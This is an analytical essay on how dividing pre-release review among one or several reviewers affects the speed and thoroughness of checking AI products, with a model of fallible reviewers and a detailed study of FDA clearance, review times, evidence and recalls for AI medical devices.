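# How the structure of pre-release review affects the speed and thoroughness of checking AI products

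## What pre-release review is and how it can be divided

Pre-release review is any check that a body other than the developer carries out before a product is sold, put into service or opened to users. Medicines, aircraft and medical devices have gone through such checks for decades. Many AI products now do too, including software that reads medical scans, self-driving cars, chat assistants and frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time). In some of these fields one authority decides for a whole market, while in others several bodies share the decision. How they share it can affect how long a developer waits, what reviewers examine, and how easily a poor product avoids a strict reviewer.

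Review by someone other than the developer matters because a developer may not test for serious dangers. In 1937 the American company S.E. Massengill sold a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide after its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance. Nobody had tested whether it was toxic, and it contained diethylene glycol, a poison. More than 100 people died, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models. Congress responded in 1938 with a law requiring firms to submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug.

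### What a reviewer can stop

Reviews differ most in what happens when the reviewer says no, or says nothing at all.

Approval is the strongest form. *Certified Safe* defines approval regulation as a scheme in which a firm may not legally sell a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has explicitly agreed on the basis of experiments that demonstrate its safety. Silence means no, so a slow regulator costs the developer money. The 1938 drug law worked the other way round: the FDA had 60 days to refuse a drug, and a company that heard nothing could start selling. There a slow regulator lost its veto. (In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused birth defects, Congress gave the agency 180 days and added clinical trials of effectiveness as well as safety.)

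Under certification, a body examines the product against written requirements and issues a certificate if it meets them. If another rule forbids sale without a certificate, the certifier has the same power as a regulator, even if it is a private company. Otherwise, the certificate shows that the product met the requirements, but the developer can sell the product without it. California's SB 813, which passed in September 2026, lets organisations earn an official designation as verifiers of AI systems but does not oblige any developer to use them (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*).

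Filing means that the developer lodges documents with an authority. It can be nearly as strong as approval or have almost no force, depending on whether the authority may withhold its acceptance and whether the product may launch in the meantime. Notification is weaker because the developer only tells the authority what it is about to do and needs no answer. If the authority objects, it has to use some other power, such as an order to suspend the product. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of governance capacity, combines approval, licensing and filing requirements into a single indicator. This makes counting easier, but a country whose authority can block a release can score the same as one whose authority only receives documents. The index also covers arrangements for suspension and withdrawal, which is useful because a country with weak checks before release may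 still have strong powers to withdraw a product afterwards.

Finally, under voluntary access, the developer chooses to let outsiders test the product before release. The testers can warn, persuade and perhaps publish, but they cannot block the release. According to Kalkar and colleagues, outside evaluation of frontier models typically happens when the company opts in or when it commissions and pays for the work, and either way the company controls the terms. They cite reports of developers who limited what evaluators could see and demanded very short turnaround times. A voluntary test may still change a release, since a developer that learns of a serious flaw may well fix it.

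### One reviewer or several

In single-body review, one authority decides for the whole market, as the FDA does for AI medical devices in the United States. There are several ways to split that decision, and they affect the speed and thoroughness of review differently.

With alternative reviewers, approval from any one of them opens the whole market. A company that wants to sell an AI medical device in the European Union can go to any suitable one of some fifty notified bodies. These are organisations that EU states designate to certify products against EU law, and the manufacturer pays them. Cumulative reviewers must all approve. A robotaxi company in California, for instance, needs permits from both the Department of Motor Vehicles and the Public Utilities Commission before it can charge passengers for driverless rides. Territorial reviewers each decide only for their own state or country,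 so the Californian permits do not allow the company to operate in any other state.

The robotaxi case shows that when review is split by territory, one product can still face cumulative reviewers within a territory. Regimes also change form through reliance, in which one regulator uses another's assessment in place of all or part of its own. If every state accepted whatever the first state had approved, the territorial reviewers would become alternative reviewers, regardless of what the statute called them.

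How review is divided affects how much a developer can gain from regulatory arbitrage, which means choosing where to apply, test or launch because the rules or reviewers there are easier. Under alternative review, a developer that finds the easiest reviewer can gain access to the entire market. Under territorial review, it can gain access to one territory, plus any head start from launching there. Under cumulative review, it gains little because it cannot skip the stricter reviewers.

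Kalkar and colleagues argue that reviewers should not automatically rely on a finding about an AI system from another jurisdiction, workflow or group of users, because the system's performance and risks can change with its configuration and surroundings. This is a good reason for a second review where roads, patients or languages differ, but a much weaker one where the second reviewer would run the same tests on the same model.

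### A model of fallible reviewers

The standard model of these choices comes from economics. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) studied how the arrangement of fallible decision-makers affects the errors they make as a group. A reviewer can pass a bad product or reject a good one. Sah and Stiglitz compared a "polyarchy", where one evaluator can accept a project that another has rejected, with a "hierarchy", where every evaluator must agree to a project. A polyarchy corresponds to alternative reviewers, and a hierarchy to cumulative reviewers. The model applies even if the evaluators are diligent and honest. Its premise, as Sah (1991) states it in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, is that a person can typically extract only part of the relevant information from limited data.

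If every reviewer passes 90% of good products and 20% of bad ones, a single reviewer who checks 80 good products and 20 bad ones passes 72 of the good and 4 of the bad.

Suppose a second reviewer has the same error rates and makes mistakes independently of the first. If the two are alternatives, a good product fails only when both reject it, which happens with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so 79.2 good products get through. A bad product fails with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so 7.2 bad ones get through. If the two are cumulative, a good product passes with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and a bad one with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so 64.8 good products and 0.8 bad ones get through.

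| Structure | Good products passed (of 80) | Bad products passed (of 20) | Bad share of all passed | Reviews carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 72 | 4 | 5.3% | 100 |
| Two alternative reviewers | 79.2 | 7.2 | 8.3% | 124 |
| Two cumulative reviewers | 64.8 | 0.8 | 1.2% | 176 |
| Any two of three reviewers | 77.8 | 2.1 | 2.6% | 221 |

(The last column assumes that reviewers work one after another and stop once the outcome is settled. Two alternatives need only 124 reviews because the second reviewer sees just the 24 products that the first one turned down.)

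The best structure depends on how much worse one error is than the other. Compared with a single reviewer, two alternative reviewers approve 7.2 more good products and 3.2 more bad ones, while two cumulative reviewers approve fewer of each by the same amounts. Both changes therefore break even when a bad product on the market does 2.25 times the harm of a good product kept off it. Above that ratio cumulative review is better, and below it alternative review is better, so a single reviewer is never strictly better than both.

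That seemingly strong argument against single-body review leaves out the expense of reviewing. Sah and Stiglitz's *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) weighs the gains from more extensive evaluation against its expense and adds committees to the comparison. In the last row of the table, a committee that requires any two of three reviewers to agree makes both kinds of error less often than a single reviewer, but needs more than twice as many reviews. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) describes later research that also found that intermediate structures reach trade-offs neither pure form can, though they require consulting more people.

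Alternative review, in which a product needs only one reviewer's approval, stops fewer bad products as the number of reviewers grows. If each reviewer independently rejects 80% of bad products, and a bad product can be submitted to five reviewers in turn, all five will reject it about 33% of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). It therefore passes about 67% of the time, compared with 20% under a single reviewer.

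Suppose territorial review is split among ten states of equal size, which independently review the same bad product and each have a 20% chance of letting it in. On average two states admit it, so the expected exposure is a fifth of the market, the same as with one national reviewer who has the same error rate. But the national reviewer's mistake exposes the whole country, while the chance that all ten states err together is about one in ten million, although the chance that at least one errs is 89%. Sah argues more generally that, other things equal, concentrating political authority in fewer hands makes performance more volatile without changing its average.

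Two reviews that average six months each take twelve months on average in sequence and between six and twelve in parallel, depending on how unpredictable their durations are. If each takes exactly six months, the parallel total is six months. If the durations follow an exponential distribution, a review that has already run for a long time is no closer to finishing than a new one. The first of the two then finishes after three months on average, because either might finish at any moment, and the other takes six more, for a total of nine. With five such reviews, the last finishes after 13.7 months on average in parallel, compared with thirty in sequence.

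With cumulative reviewers, nobody can use the product until those nine months have passed. With territorial reviewers, one market opens after three months and the other after nine, a six-month gap between two regulators who work at the same average speed. Review time also makes it less attractive to try five reviewers in turn. A company that keeps submitting a bad product until it passes or no reviewers are left goes through 3.4 reviews on average, which takes about 20 months. That might be acceptable to a patient company but not to one in a fast-moving market.

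A review's length and its error rates are related, but these figures don't account for that. Sah notes that spending longer on a decision may make it less fallible, but the delay may also make it less valuable. Sah also notes that coordination almost always adds delay because some decisions have to wait for others.

### Where the model breaks

The assumption most likely to fail is that the reviewers' verdicts are independent. Two reviewers who read the same file, written by the same developer, will tend to miss the same things. If the second reviewer repeats the first one's verdict half the time, two cumulative reviewers pass 2.4 bad products, compared with 0.8 for the independent pair. If their verdicts always agree, the second reviewer adds time without catching any more bad products.

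In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) work out the general case. In their version of the Sah–Stiglitz model, shared errors weaken the hierarchy's protection against approving bad products and the polyarchy's protection against rejecting good ones. As the correlation approaches one, a panel of any fixed size behaves more and more like a single reviewer. They then measured the correlation in 174,384 verdicts that 28 language models gave on tasks such as fact-checking and code review. Among openly available models from different families, it averaged about 0.6 on a scale where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. The algebra also applies to regulators, but the 0.6 figure does not, because it was measured on language models.

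There is older evidence about people. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had students at two universities write 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work among themselves, and ran a million tests on each. The programs were very good: six never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of tests. Yet several programs failed on the same test substantially more often than independence would predict, and on some tests eight failed together. The authors had suspected as much, on the grounds that some parts of a problem are simply harder and people go wrong in the same places. That seems likely to hold for reviewers of a complicated AI system too, though programmers writing code are only an analogy. (Shared errors do have one benefit. They take away much of the gain from trying five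 reviewers, since the fifth will probably object to whatever the first one did.)

Cumulative review can also reduce effort, since a reviewer who knows that someone else is checking may check less. If each of two cumulative reviewers relaxes until it passes 45% of bad products, the pair together passes 0.45 × 0.45, or about 20%, the same as one careful reviewer working alone. Gailmard's *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* models a version of this problem among legislators who oversee an agency. Audits are costly and everyone learns the findings, so at some levels of cost the legislators together audit less than their joint interest requires. Ting's *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003) also finds that several agencies can be less effective than one. But when agencies' aims differ from those of the politicians who set them up, having more than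 one can help, though less so if even a single agency broadly shares the politicians' aims. So a second reviewer can still be worth adding, despite some slacking, if the worry is that the first one has the wrong priorities.

The dispute over guards at American nuclear plants raises similar issues. Sagan, in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that extra security forces can increase the risks they are meant to reduce, through common errors, shirking, and overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel protected. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system, and the results supported two of these three mechanisms. But Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that such arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, not that more guards would bring no substantial benefit. Bunn's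 reply seems right for review bodies too. The mechanisms reduce what a second reviewer contributes, but whether they eliminate it is an empirical question.

The remaining problem is payment, which mostly affects alternative reviewers. The model treats each reviewer's pass rate as fixed, but a reviewer that depends on fees from the companies it reviews, and can lose them to a rival, has a reason to raise that rate. Experiments on paid inspectors have examined this effect directly. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) starts from the observation that certifiers have to cater first to sellers when sellers choose the certifier. In that paper's model, sellers may apply to a demanding certifier and, if it rejects them without disclosing the rejection, apply to an easier one.

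This is not the same as the five tries above. There, the bad product gets through by luck. In the model of Farhi and colleagues certifiers of the same type always reach the same verdict, so a second application pays only if the standard drops. What restrains sellers is stigma: buyers suspect that a product with a second-tier certificate failed somewhere else. I would expect that restraint to be weak

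 where the law treats every certificate as equal and the buyer never notices who issued it. Compulsory disclosure of rejections is the obvious remedy, but in their model it helps sellers and has an ambiguous effect on buyers, who end up knowing less about quality. Restricting the choice of reviewer may work better. Lerner and Tirole (2004), in *A Model of Forum Shopping*, find that the sponsor of a technical standard has to concede more to users when it has fewer certifiers to choose from.

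### Measuring speed and thoroughness

Review time is commonly measured in several ways, which can give different results for the same regime. The regulator's time counts only the days the file is with the regulator, so it excludes the time the developer spends answering questions. It is the fairest measure of how fast officials work, but a regulator can shorten it by asking more questions. Total time runs from submission to decision. It is closer to what the developer experiences, but it doesn't separate the reviewer's delays from the applicant's. Neither measure includes the months spent gathering evidence or waiting for a reviewer with free capacity.

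The launch gap is the time between a product's release in one market and its release in another. It includes some of that hidden delay, such as when a developer puts off applying because the review looks difficult. It also reflects many factors unrelated to review, such as translation, prices and market size. A gap calculated only from products that reached both markets leaves out those that never reached the second.

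A review may also be short for bad reasons. Where access is voluntary, its length may reflect the developer's release date more than the evaluator's efficiency. Farhi and colleagues also consider certifiers who enter a market by trading accuracy for a quick turnaround. Such a certifier would look like an improvement if reviews were compared on speed alone.

Thoroughness is harder to measure. One can look at the evidence a reviewer requires, such as a product description, test results, or a clinical trial, or at the tests the reviewer runs itself rather than reads about in the developer's file. Both describe what goes into a review, but a long list of required documents is weak evidence of how closely anyone reads them. The scope of the finding is also informative. Kalkar and colleagues want every verification record to state the version under review, its permitted uses, and the parts the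 reviewer left out. They would also require a new assessment when the developer deploys an updated version, which could be often for AI products.

Recalls are corrections or removals of products already on the market because of a defect or a breach of the rules. Unlike the other measures, they can reflect how many bad products reviewers let through, but they include only the defects that someone notices, reports and acts on. In the example of the 100 products, 5.3% of the products on the market are bad with a single reviewer, and 8.3% are bad with two alternative reviewers. If the authorities find every bad product in the first case but only half in the second, the recall rates are 5.3% and 4.2%, so the regime that lets more bad products through looks safer.

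Usage and age also distort recall figures, because faults appear sooner in widely used products and older products have had longer to fail. Legal definitions differ too, so a software update that fixes a fault may count as a recall in one country and as routine maintenance in another. Recalls also reflect only one of the two errors in the Sah–Stiglitz model, the approval of bad products. They don't include good products that were wrongly refused, so a reviewer that refused everything would have no recalls.

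## AI medical devices in the United States: clearance by one agency

In the United States, the FDA alone decides whether a company may sell an AI medical device, and its decision covers every state. A company that it turns down has no other American regulator to try. Most of the products are software that reads medical images. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, counted 1,357 authorised AI devices up to 5 December 2025, 1,059 of them in radiology. (The count depends on the list. Shermatov, Robin and Geuna (2026), in *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry*, found 1,247 on the FDA's own list that month, whereas Abulibdeh and colleagues also used an American College of Radiology catalogue.)

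### The three routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and a device's class largely determines its route through review. Nearly all AI devices fall into class II, the middle class.

Most AI medical devices go through 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the federal law on drugs and devices. The manufacturer names a "predicate", a similar device already legally on the market, and submits evidence that its product is substantially equivalent. FDA staff first check that the file is complete. Reviewers then aim to raise their main questions within 60 days and decide within 90, not counting the time the manufacturer takes to answer.

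Comparing a new device with a predicate reduces the evidence its maker must submit. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* that the route does not require independent clinical evidence for every new device. One of their examples is THINQ, a brain-imaging program. Its maker compared the program's results with brain images that experts had labelled, and checked that repeat scans gave consistent results.

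Comparing a new device with an earlier one, called its predicate, may be enough when the two differ only slightly. But small differences can add up over a chain of predicates, so that the latest device is very different from the first. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, traced the predicates of the AI devices that the FDA cleared in 2024. The median predicate had been on the market for only 2.2 years, and 50 of the 141 different predicates were not AI products. A device that its maker has voluntarily recalled can still serve as a predicate, according to Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*.

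The De Novo route is for a device of low or moderate risk that has no predicate. The manufacturer has to show that general controls, which apply to all devices, can reasonably assure safety and effectiveness, either alone or with special controls written for the new type. Once the FDA grants the request, the device can serve as a predicate, so competitors can follow by an easier route than the first company took.

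Premarket approval is the strictest route, and usually applies to class III devices, whose failure could cause serious injury or illness. Here a likeness to an older product is not enough, and the manufacturer has to establish that its own device is safe and effective. Very few AI devices go this way. Of the 903 that Windecker and colleagues examined, 877 came through 510(k), 22 through De Novo and two through premarket approval. (The other two were exempt from 510(k).)

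A manufacturer can't choose its reviewer, but it has some choice of route. If it can find a plausible predicate, it avoids De Novo review, and it may be able to describe its product's purpose narrowly enough to match one. Almarie and colleagues think the shorter reviews and lower evidence thresholds of 510(k) probably encourage manufacturers to do this. They also cite a systematic review in which nearly a fifth of AI devices on the American market were described as having abilities outside their cleared uses. This is regulatory arbitrage between routes rather than between reviewers. A single agency can at least notice it, because it receives every application.

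### Updating a device without a new submission

The maker of AI software, unlike the maker of a hip implant, may want to change its product every few months. A significant change ordinarily needs a new submission, but a predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review expected changes in advance. In the original submission, the manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make, explains how it will build and test each one, and sets the results that an updated version must achieve. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can release any update that stays within the plan and has to return to the agency only for changes outside it.

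Suppose a company has clearance for software that finds strokes on CT scans from two makes of scanner. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software on scans from a third make, if the new version does at least as well as the old one on an agreed set of test scans. The company couldn't use the plan to make the software detect tumours.

Under such a plan, the FDA reviews a rule for accepting new versions, and the manufacturer applies it. Kalkar and colleagues wanted a new assessment whenever a developer deploys an updated version. The plan provides for one, but the manufacturer carries it out. The safety of this arrangement depends largely on the test set, which may no longer resemble the patients the device is used on by the time the update is ready.

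Few manufacturers have used predetermined change control plans so far. Of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, Almarie and colleagues found plans in the public summaries of 28. They suggest that manufacturers are still unsure how to meet the FDA's expectations, and the guidance was new that year. For one kind of product, the plan is now part of the legal definition. An order that took effect on 17 June 2026 places machine-learning software for measuring radiology images, "with a predetermined change control plan", in class II, according to PolicyRisk's *FDA Eases Path for AI Radiology Tools*. The classification dates from a De Novo decision of February 2023, so later products of this type can use 510(k).

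### How long review takes

Almarie and colleagues found that the 168 devices authorised in 2024 took a median of 162 days from submission to authorisation. The middle half took between 106 and 230 days, and the full range was 23 to 887 days. The median was 151 days for the 159 devices that went through 510(k) and 372 days for the nine that went through De Novo. With so few De Novo devices, that second median could easily shift by months from one year to the next. The figures exclude applications that the FDA refused or that companies gave up on, which might have taken longer.

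For much of this time, the FDA is waiting for the manufacturer. Manufacturers pay the FDA fees, and in return the FDA commits to deadlines, most of which it counts in "FDA days". The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY 2025* defines these as the calendar days on which the agency has an accepted submission under review. Days the manufacturer spends preparing answers count as industry days, and the total is the sum of the two. The FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026) gives both figures for each of its device offices. The table shows averages for 510(k) submissions received in fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025) and decided by the end of June 2026.

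| FDA office | FDA days | Industry days | Total days | Total days for fiscal 2023 submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular | 77 | 77 | 154 | 145 |
| Ophthalmic, anaesthesia, respiratory, ENT and dental | 81 | 79 | 160 | 161 |
| Gastrorenal, obstetric, general hospital and urology | 78 | 77 | 155 | 165 |

In all three offices, the agency and the manufacturers each account for about half of the wait. These offices review every kind of device, and most AI products go to a separate radiology office, so the split for AI devices could differ. But the total waits are close to the 151-day median for AI devices, which suggests that AI products don't take much longer to clear than other devices.

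The deadline shapes the agency's half. In the cardiovascular office, about half of the decisions came between day 86 and day 90. Either the reviews need that long or staff use all the time they have. The third fee agreement added goals for total time, which the agency can't shorten by asking extra questions. Trunzo (2025), in a statement for the industry association AdvaMed, links this change to patients' access to devices.

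The FDA can meet its goals on one clock and miss on the other in the same year. The agency reported that it had met 14 of its review goals for fiscal 2024 submissions and missed one, the goal for total time to a 510(k) decision. Two goals were still open. The total-time goal started at 128 days for fiscal 2023 and fell to 112 by 2025, according to *MDUFA VI vs. MDUFA V*, a comparison of two fee agreements by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics.

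According to Innolitics, the FDA currently aims to decide 70% of De Novo requests within 150 FDA days. If it met that target for the nine AI devices of 2024, manufacturers took well over half of the typical 372 days. The time was split more evenly for premarket approval. For fiscal 2024 applications that did not go to an advisory panel, the FDA took 171 days on average and manufacturers took 149, for a total of 320.

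The count of FDA days can leave out some waiting time, because if a submission fails the first check for completeness, the count starts only when the agency receives the amendment that corrects it. In the office for ophthalmic and related devices, 44% of submissions failed this check in fiscal 2023, compared with 10% in fiscal 2024.

### What evidence stands behind a clearance

The FDA publishes a summary of most decisions. Windecker and colleagues examined 903 devices, 505 of which had a summary that reported a clinical performance study. For 218 the documents stated that there had been no such study, and for 180 they didn't specify. A "clinical performance study" can be fairly modest. Of the 505 studies, 193 were retrospective, which generally means that the manufacturer ran its software on existing scans or records. Another 41 were prospective but not randomised, and 12 were randomised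 trials. The remaining 259 summaries did not state the design. In a slightly older set of 691 devices, Lin and colleagues found a median of 300 participants among the summaries that gave a sample size.

Abulibdeh and colleagues applied a stricter standard and found far less evidence. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered clinical trial. Twelve had posted results, and 12 had led to a peer-reviewed publication. Just three had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function. Most of the others measured diagnostic accuracy. In radiology, the field with the most products by far, three of the 1,059 devices had a registered trial.

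The abstract describes all 34 trials as prospective, but a table in the same paper lists four as retrospective. The figure of 34 is also probably too low. Windecker and colleagues counted 53 devices with prospective or randomised studies on a shorter list. Abulibdeh and colleagues found registrations through links on the FDA's summary pages, so they would have missed any trial that the page did not link to. The finding about patient outcomes looks more reliable, because Lin and colleagues used a different method, reading the decision summaries, and also found only three devices with data on patient outcomes.

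How much this matters depends on the product. A program that measures the volume of a liver may only need to measure it correctly, but one that decides which patient a doctor sees first could do harm that an accuracy test would miss. For instance, doctors might look less carefully at the scans it ranks low. In the 2024 group, only 49 of 168 public summaries gave both sensitivity (the share of real cases that a device finds) and specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly clears). But reviewers may have seen figures that the summaries leave out, and neither measure applies to some products, such as software that sharpens images. Abulibdeh and colleagues accept that missing public evidence does not prove poor oversight. Without that evidence, however, a hospital can't check how well a device was reviewed.

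They are less convincing when they contrast AI with implants, which they believe cannot reach patients without proof of clinical impact. Windecker and colleagues found six implanted AI devices, all of which came through 510(k), and manufacturers later recalled two of them. The thin evidence seems to come from the 510(k) route more than from anything about AI. It can't come from reviewers competing for customers, since there is only one. (This is worth remembering when looking at Europe, where the notified bodies do compete.)

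### Two studies of recalls

If clearing devices on little evidence lets bad products through, devices without clinical studies should be recalled more often. Two studies have tested this on nearly the same set of products: *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) and *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

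| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI devices | 950 | 903 |
| Devices with a recall | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Recall data up to | November 2024 | August 2024 |
| Summary silent about studies | Counts as no validation | Separate category |
| Outcome | Any recall | Time until recall |
| Adjusted result | Odds ratio 2.8 for no reported validation (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7) | Hazard ratio 1.39 for missing study information (95% interval 0.84 to 3.52) |

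An odds ratio of 2.8 means the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation. A hazard ratio compares the rate of recalls over time. When recalls are this rare, the two measures are similar, so the choice between them doesn't explain the gap.

The raw data of the two studies hardly differ either. In the study by Ren and colleagues, manufacturers recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study (17 of 218), 2.6% of those with one (13 of 505), and 7.2% of those whose documents gave no information about one (13 of 180). Lee and colleagues in effect combined this last group with the devices without a study. Doing the same with Ren and colleagues' data gives 30 recalls among 398 devices and an unadjusted odds ratio of about 3.1, close to the 2.8 in their study.

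The disagreement comes mostly from the adjustments. Lee and colleagues adjusted for the type of company, the medical specialty and whether clearance came before 2020. Ren and colleagues considered more than 30 variables, including an important one, whether the product is software alone or combines software with a physical device. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of the combined products but only 2.1% of the software-only ones. Many recalls of combined products have little to do with AI. Lin and colleagues' list includes a faulty locking mechanism, a probe handle that might crack, and lubricating grease that left marks on head scans. If scanners and other hardware are also less likely to come with a clinical study of the AI, some of the 2.8 figure reflects hardware faults.

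On the other hand, Ren and colleagues may have adjusted for too much. Their model includes reports of problems after release, such as malfunction reports and manufacturers' safety notices. If a manufacturer skips validation, users may report wrong results, and those reports may lead to a recall. Holding the reports constant therefore removes part of the effect of poor validation that the study set out to measure. Their statistical method also pulls weak associations towards a ratio of 1. This is sensible with 43 recalls and so many variables, but it makes a modest effect harder to detect.

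The paper still lists missing study information as one of the most significant factors, even though the interval for its ratio includes 1, because it used a lenient standard. It counted any factor as raising the risk if the model gave at least an 80% probability that the factor's ratio was above 1. For a typical radiology product with hardware and no reported problems, the model's estimated chance of a recall within a year is 3.7% with a clinical study, 4.9% without one and 5.4% when the documents don't say whether there was one. The intervals around these figures overlap almost completely. Together, the two papers make it likely that devices without reported studies have more recalls, but they don't show how much of the difference better studies would remove.

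Lee and colleagues also found that 43.4% of recall events came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Each pairing of a recall number with a device counted as one event, which gave 182 events for 60 devices, so a few products with many recalls weigh heavily. Many AI devices are also too new to have had a late recall. The study's survival estimates address both problems because they are based on the time to each device's first recall and account for the device's age. By those estimates, 3.4% of devices have a recall within one year and 8.2% within five, so about two-fifths of the five-year risk falls in the first year. Recalls are therefore concentrated early, even if the comparison with other devices exaggerates the pattern.

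The FDA reviewed every device in both studies, so the recalls can show which of its clearances turned out badly, but not whether several agencies would have done better with the same files. Judging whether a recall rate of 5% or 6% is high or low requires a comparison with another regime that covers the same products and defines recalls similarly. Lee and colleagues also left out software updates that fixed faults but were not labeled as recalls. For AI products, these updates could make up a large share of all corrections.

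### Outside reviewers under one authority

The FDA shares some of the reviewing with outside organisations that it has accredited. For some lower-risk types of device, a manufacturer can take its 510(k) submission to one of these organisations, which reviews it and sends a recommendation to the FDA. The FDA makes the final decision. High-risk devices and those that need a De Novo request have to go directly to the agency.

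In the Sah–Stiglitz model, this arrangement combines two structures. The accredited organisations are alternative reviewers, because the manufacturer can pick one, but each is also cumulative with the FDA, because both must approve the device. The arrangement's effect depends on how closely the FDA rereads the files. If the agency repeats the whole review, it catches a lenient reviewer's mistakes but saves little time. If it approves whatever it receives, manufacturers can look for the most lenient organisation, just as they could if the FDA had no role.

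Recall data provide only limited evidence of how this has worked for AI. In the study by Ren and colleagues, manufacturers recalled 5.5% of the 437 devices of a type eligible for third-party review and 4.1% of the 466 ineligible devices. After adjustment the direction reversed, and ineligible devices had a hazard ratio of 1.67, with an interval from 0.86 to 5.05. Neither result is firm, since chance could easily produce a raw gap of about one standard error and the adjusted interval includes 1.

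Ren and colleagues suggest that ineligible devices have more recalls because they are riskier to begin with. But they also found fewer recalls among devices whose manufacturers must report each malfunction separately rather than in grouped summaries, which they suggest is due to stronger evidence requirements. Stricter treatment is therefore associated with more recalls in one case and fewer in the other, and Ren and colleagues proposed both explanations after seeing the results.

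A manufacturer whose device is eligible for third-party review can still go straight to the FDA, and the recall figures do not separate the devices that took each path. Windecker and colleagues, who assembled the data, recorded whether third-party review took place, but their published table gives only eligibility. Comparing eligible devices that took each path would be one of the few direct tests of delegation for AI products, though manufacturers with weaker products might prefer one path, which would bias the comparison.

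### Staffing and exemptions in 2025 and 2026

Relying on one agency also creates a single point of failure, and the federal government cut the FDA's staff in 2025. In Compliance's *Study Shows Extended FDA Clearance Time for Medical Devices* attributes slow 510(k) reviews to the cuts, reporting that reviews averaged 140 to 175 days and that 70% to 80% of submissions exceeded the agency's 90-day target. The 70% to 80% figure appears to confuse two measures of time, because the target is in FDA days, while the averages look like total time. By the FDA's count, the three offices in the table met the 90-day target for 93% to 98% of fiscal 2025 submissions.

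Those figures show no general slowdown. Between fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2025, average total time rose by nine days in the cardiovascular office, fell by ten in the gastrorenal office and barely changed in the third. A few slow cases from 2025 are still open and will raise the latest averages a little. The cardiovascular office does show some strain. Its share of decisions made within 90 FDA days fell from 98.8% to 95.7% and then to 93.3%, just below the 95% goal. But the decline began with submissions from fiscal 2024, most of which arrived well before the cuts. These figures don't rule out delays in the radiology office or damage to the quality of review, which review times can't measure.

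*CDRH Annual Report 2025*, an article on the FDA device centre's own report, is more positive, stating that the centre met its 2025 review times for all types of approval. That judgement was early, because at the end of September 2025 the agency still listed as undecided 14 of the 15 goals it could measure for that year's submissions. The planned fee agreement for fiscal 2028 to 2032 doesn't promise faster clearances. According to Innolitics, the total-time goal for 510(k) submissions would rise back to 128 days and return to 112 only in 2032.

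A proposal to remove the review for many radiology products would have changed far more. The FDA may exempt a class II device from 510(k) if other controls can reasonably assure its safety and effectiveness (Discoveries in Health Policy, 2025). In October 2025 a petition asked the agency to use this power for four types of software that detect, diagnose or prioritise findings on scans. The petitioner was the radiology company Harrison.ai, according to *FDA says no to partial 510(k) exemption for some AI devices* (Serebrov, 2026). A manufacturer that already had one clearance for a similar type could have launched further products without a new submission. It would also have needed a plan for monitoring them after release, along with transparency and training measures, according to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*.

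In effect, the FDA would have reviewed the manufacturer once and then trusted its later products. Many products were at stake, since the agency cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices through 510(k) in 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. The Coalition for Health AI, which represents nearly 3,000 organisations, opposed the petition. It argued that the existing system successfully filters out algorithms that could harm patients, according to Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices from premarket*. The FDA's figures for devices in general offer some support for this. Of the fiscal 2025 submissions that the three offices above decided, reviewers found between 4% and 13% not substantially equivalent to a predicate, though that finding doesn't prove that a device would have harmed anyone.

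The FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026. It cited the variable performance of such devices, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after release, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. It also declined to rely on a manufacturer's earlier clearance, because one clearance may not show that the company is competent to develop the next product. This argument seems strong for AI, where a good stroke detector is little evidence that its maker could build a good product for mammograms. It is weaker for a small extension of the same product, which is roughly what change control plans already cover.

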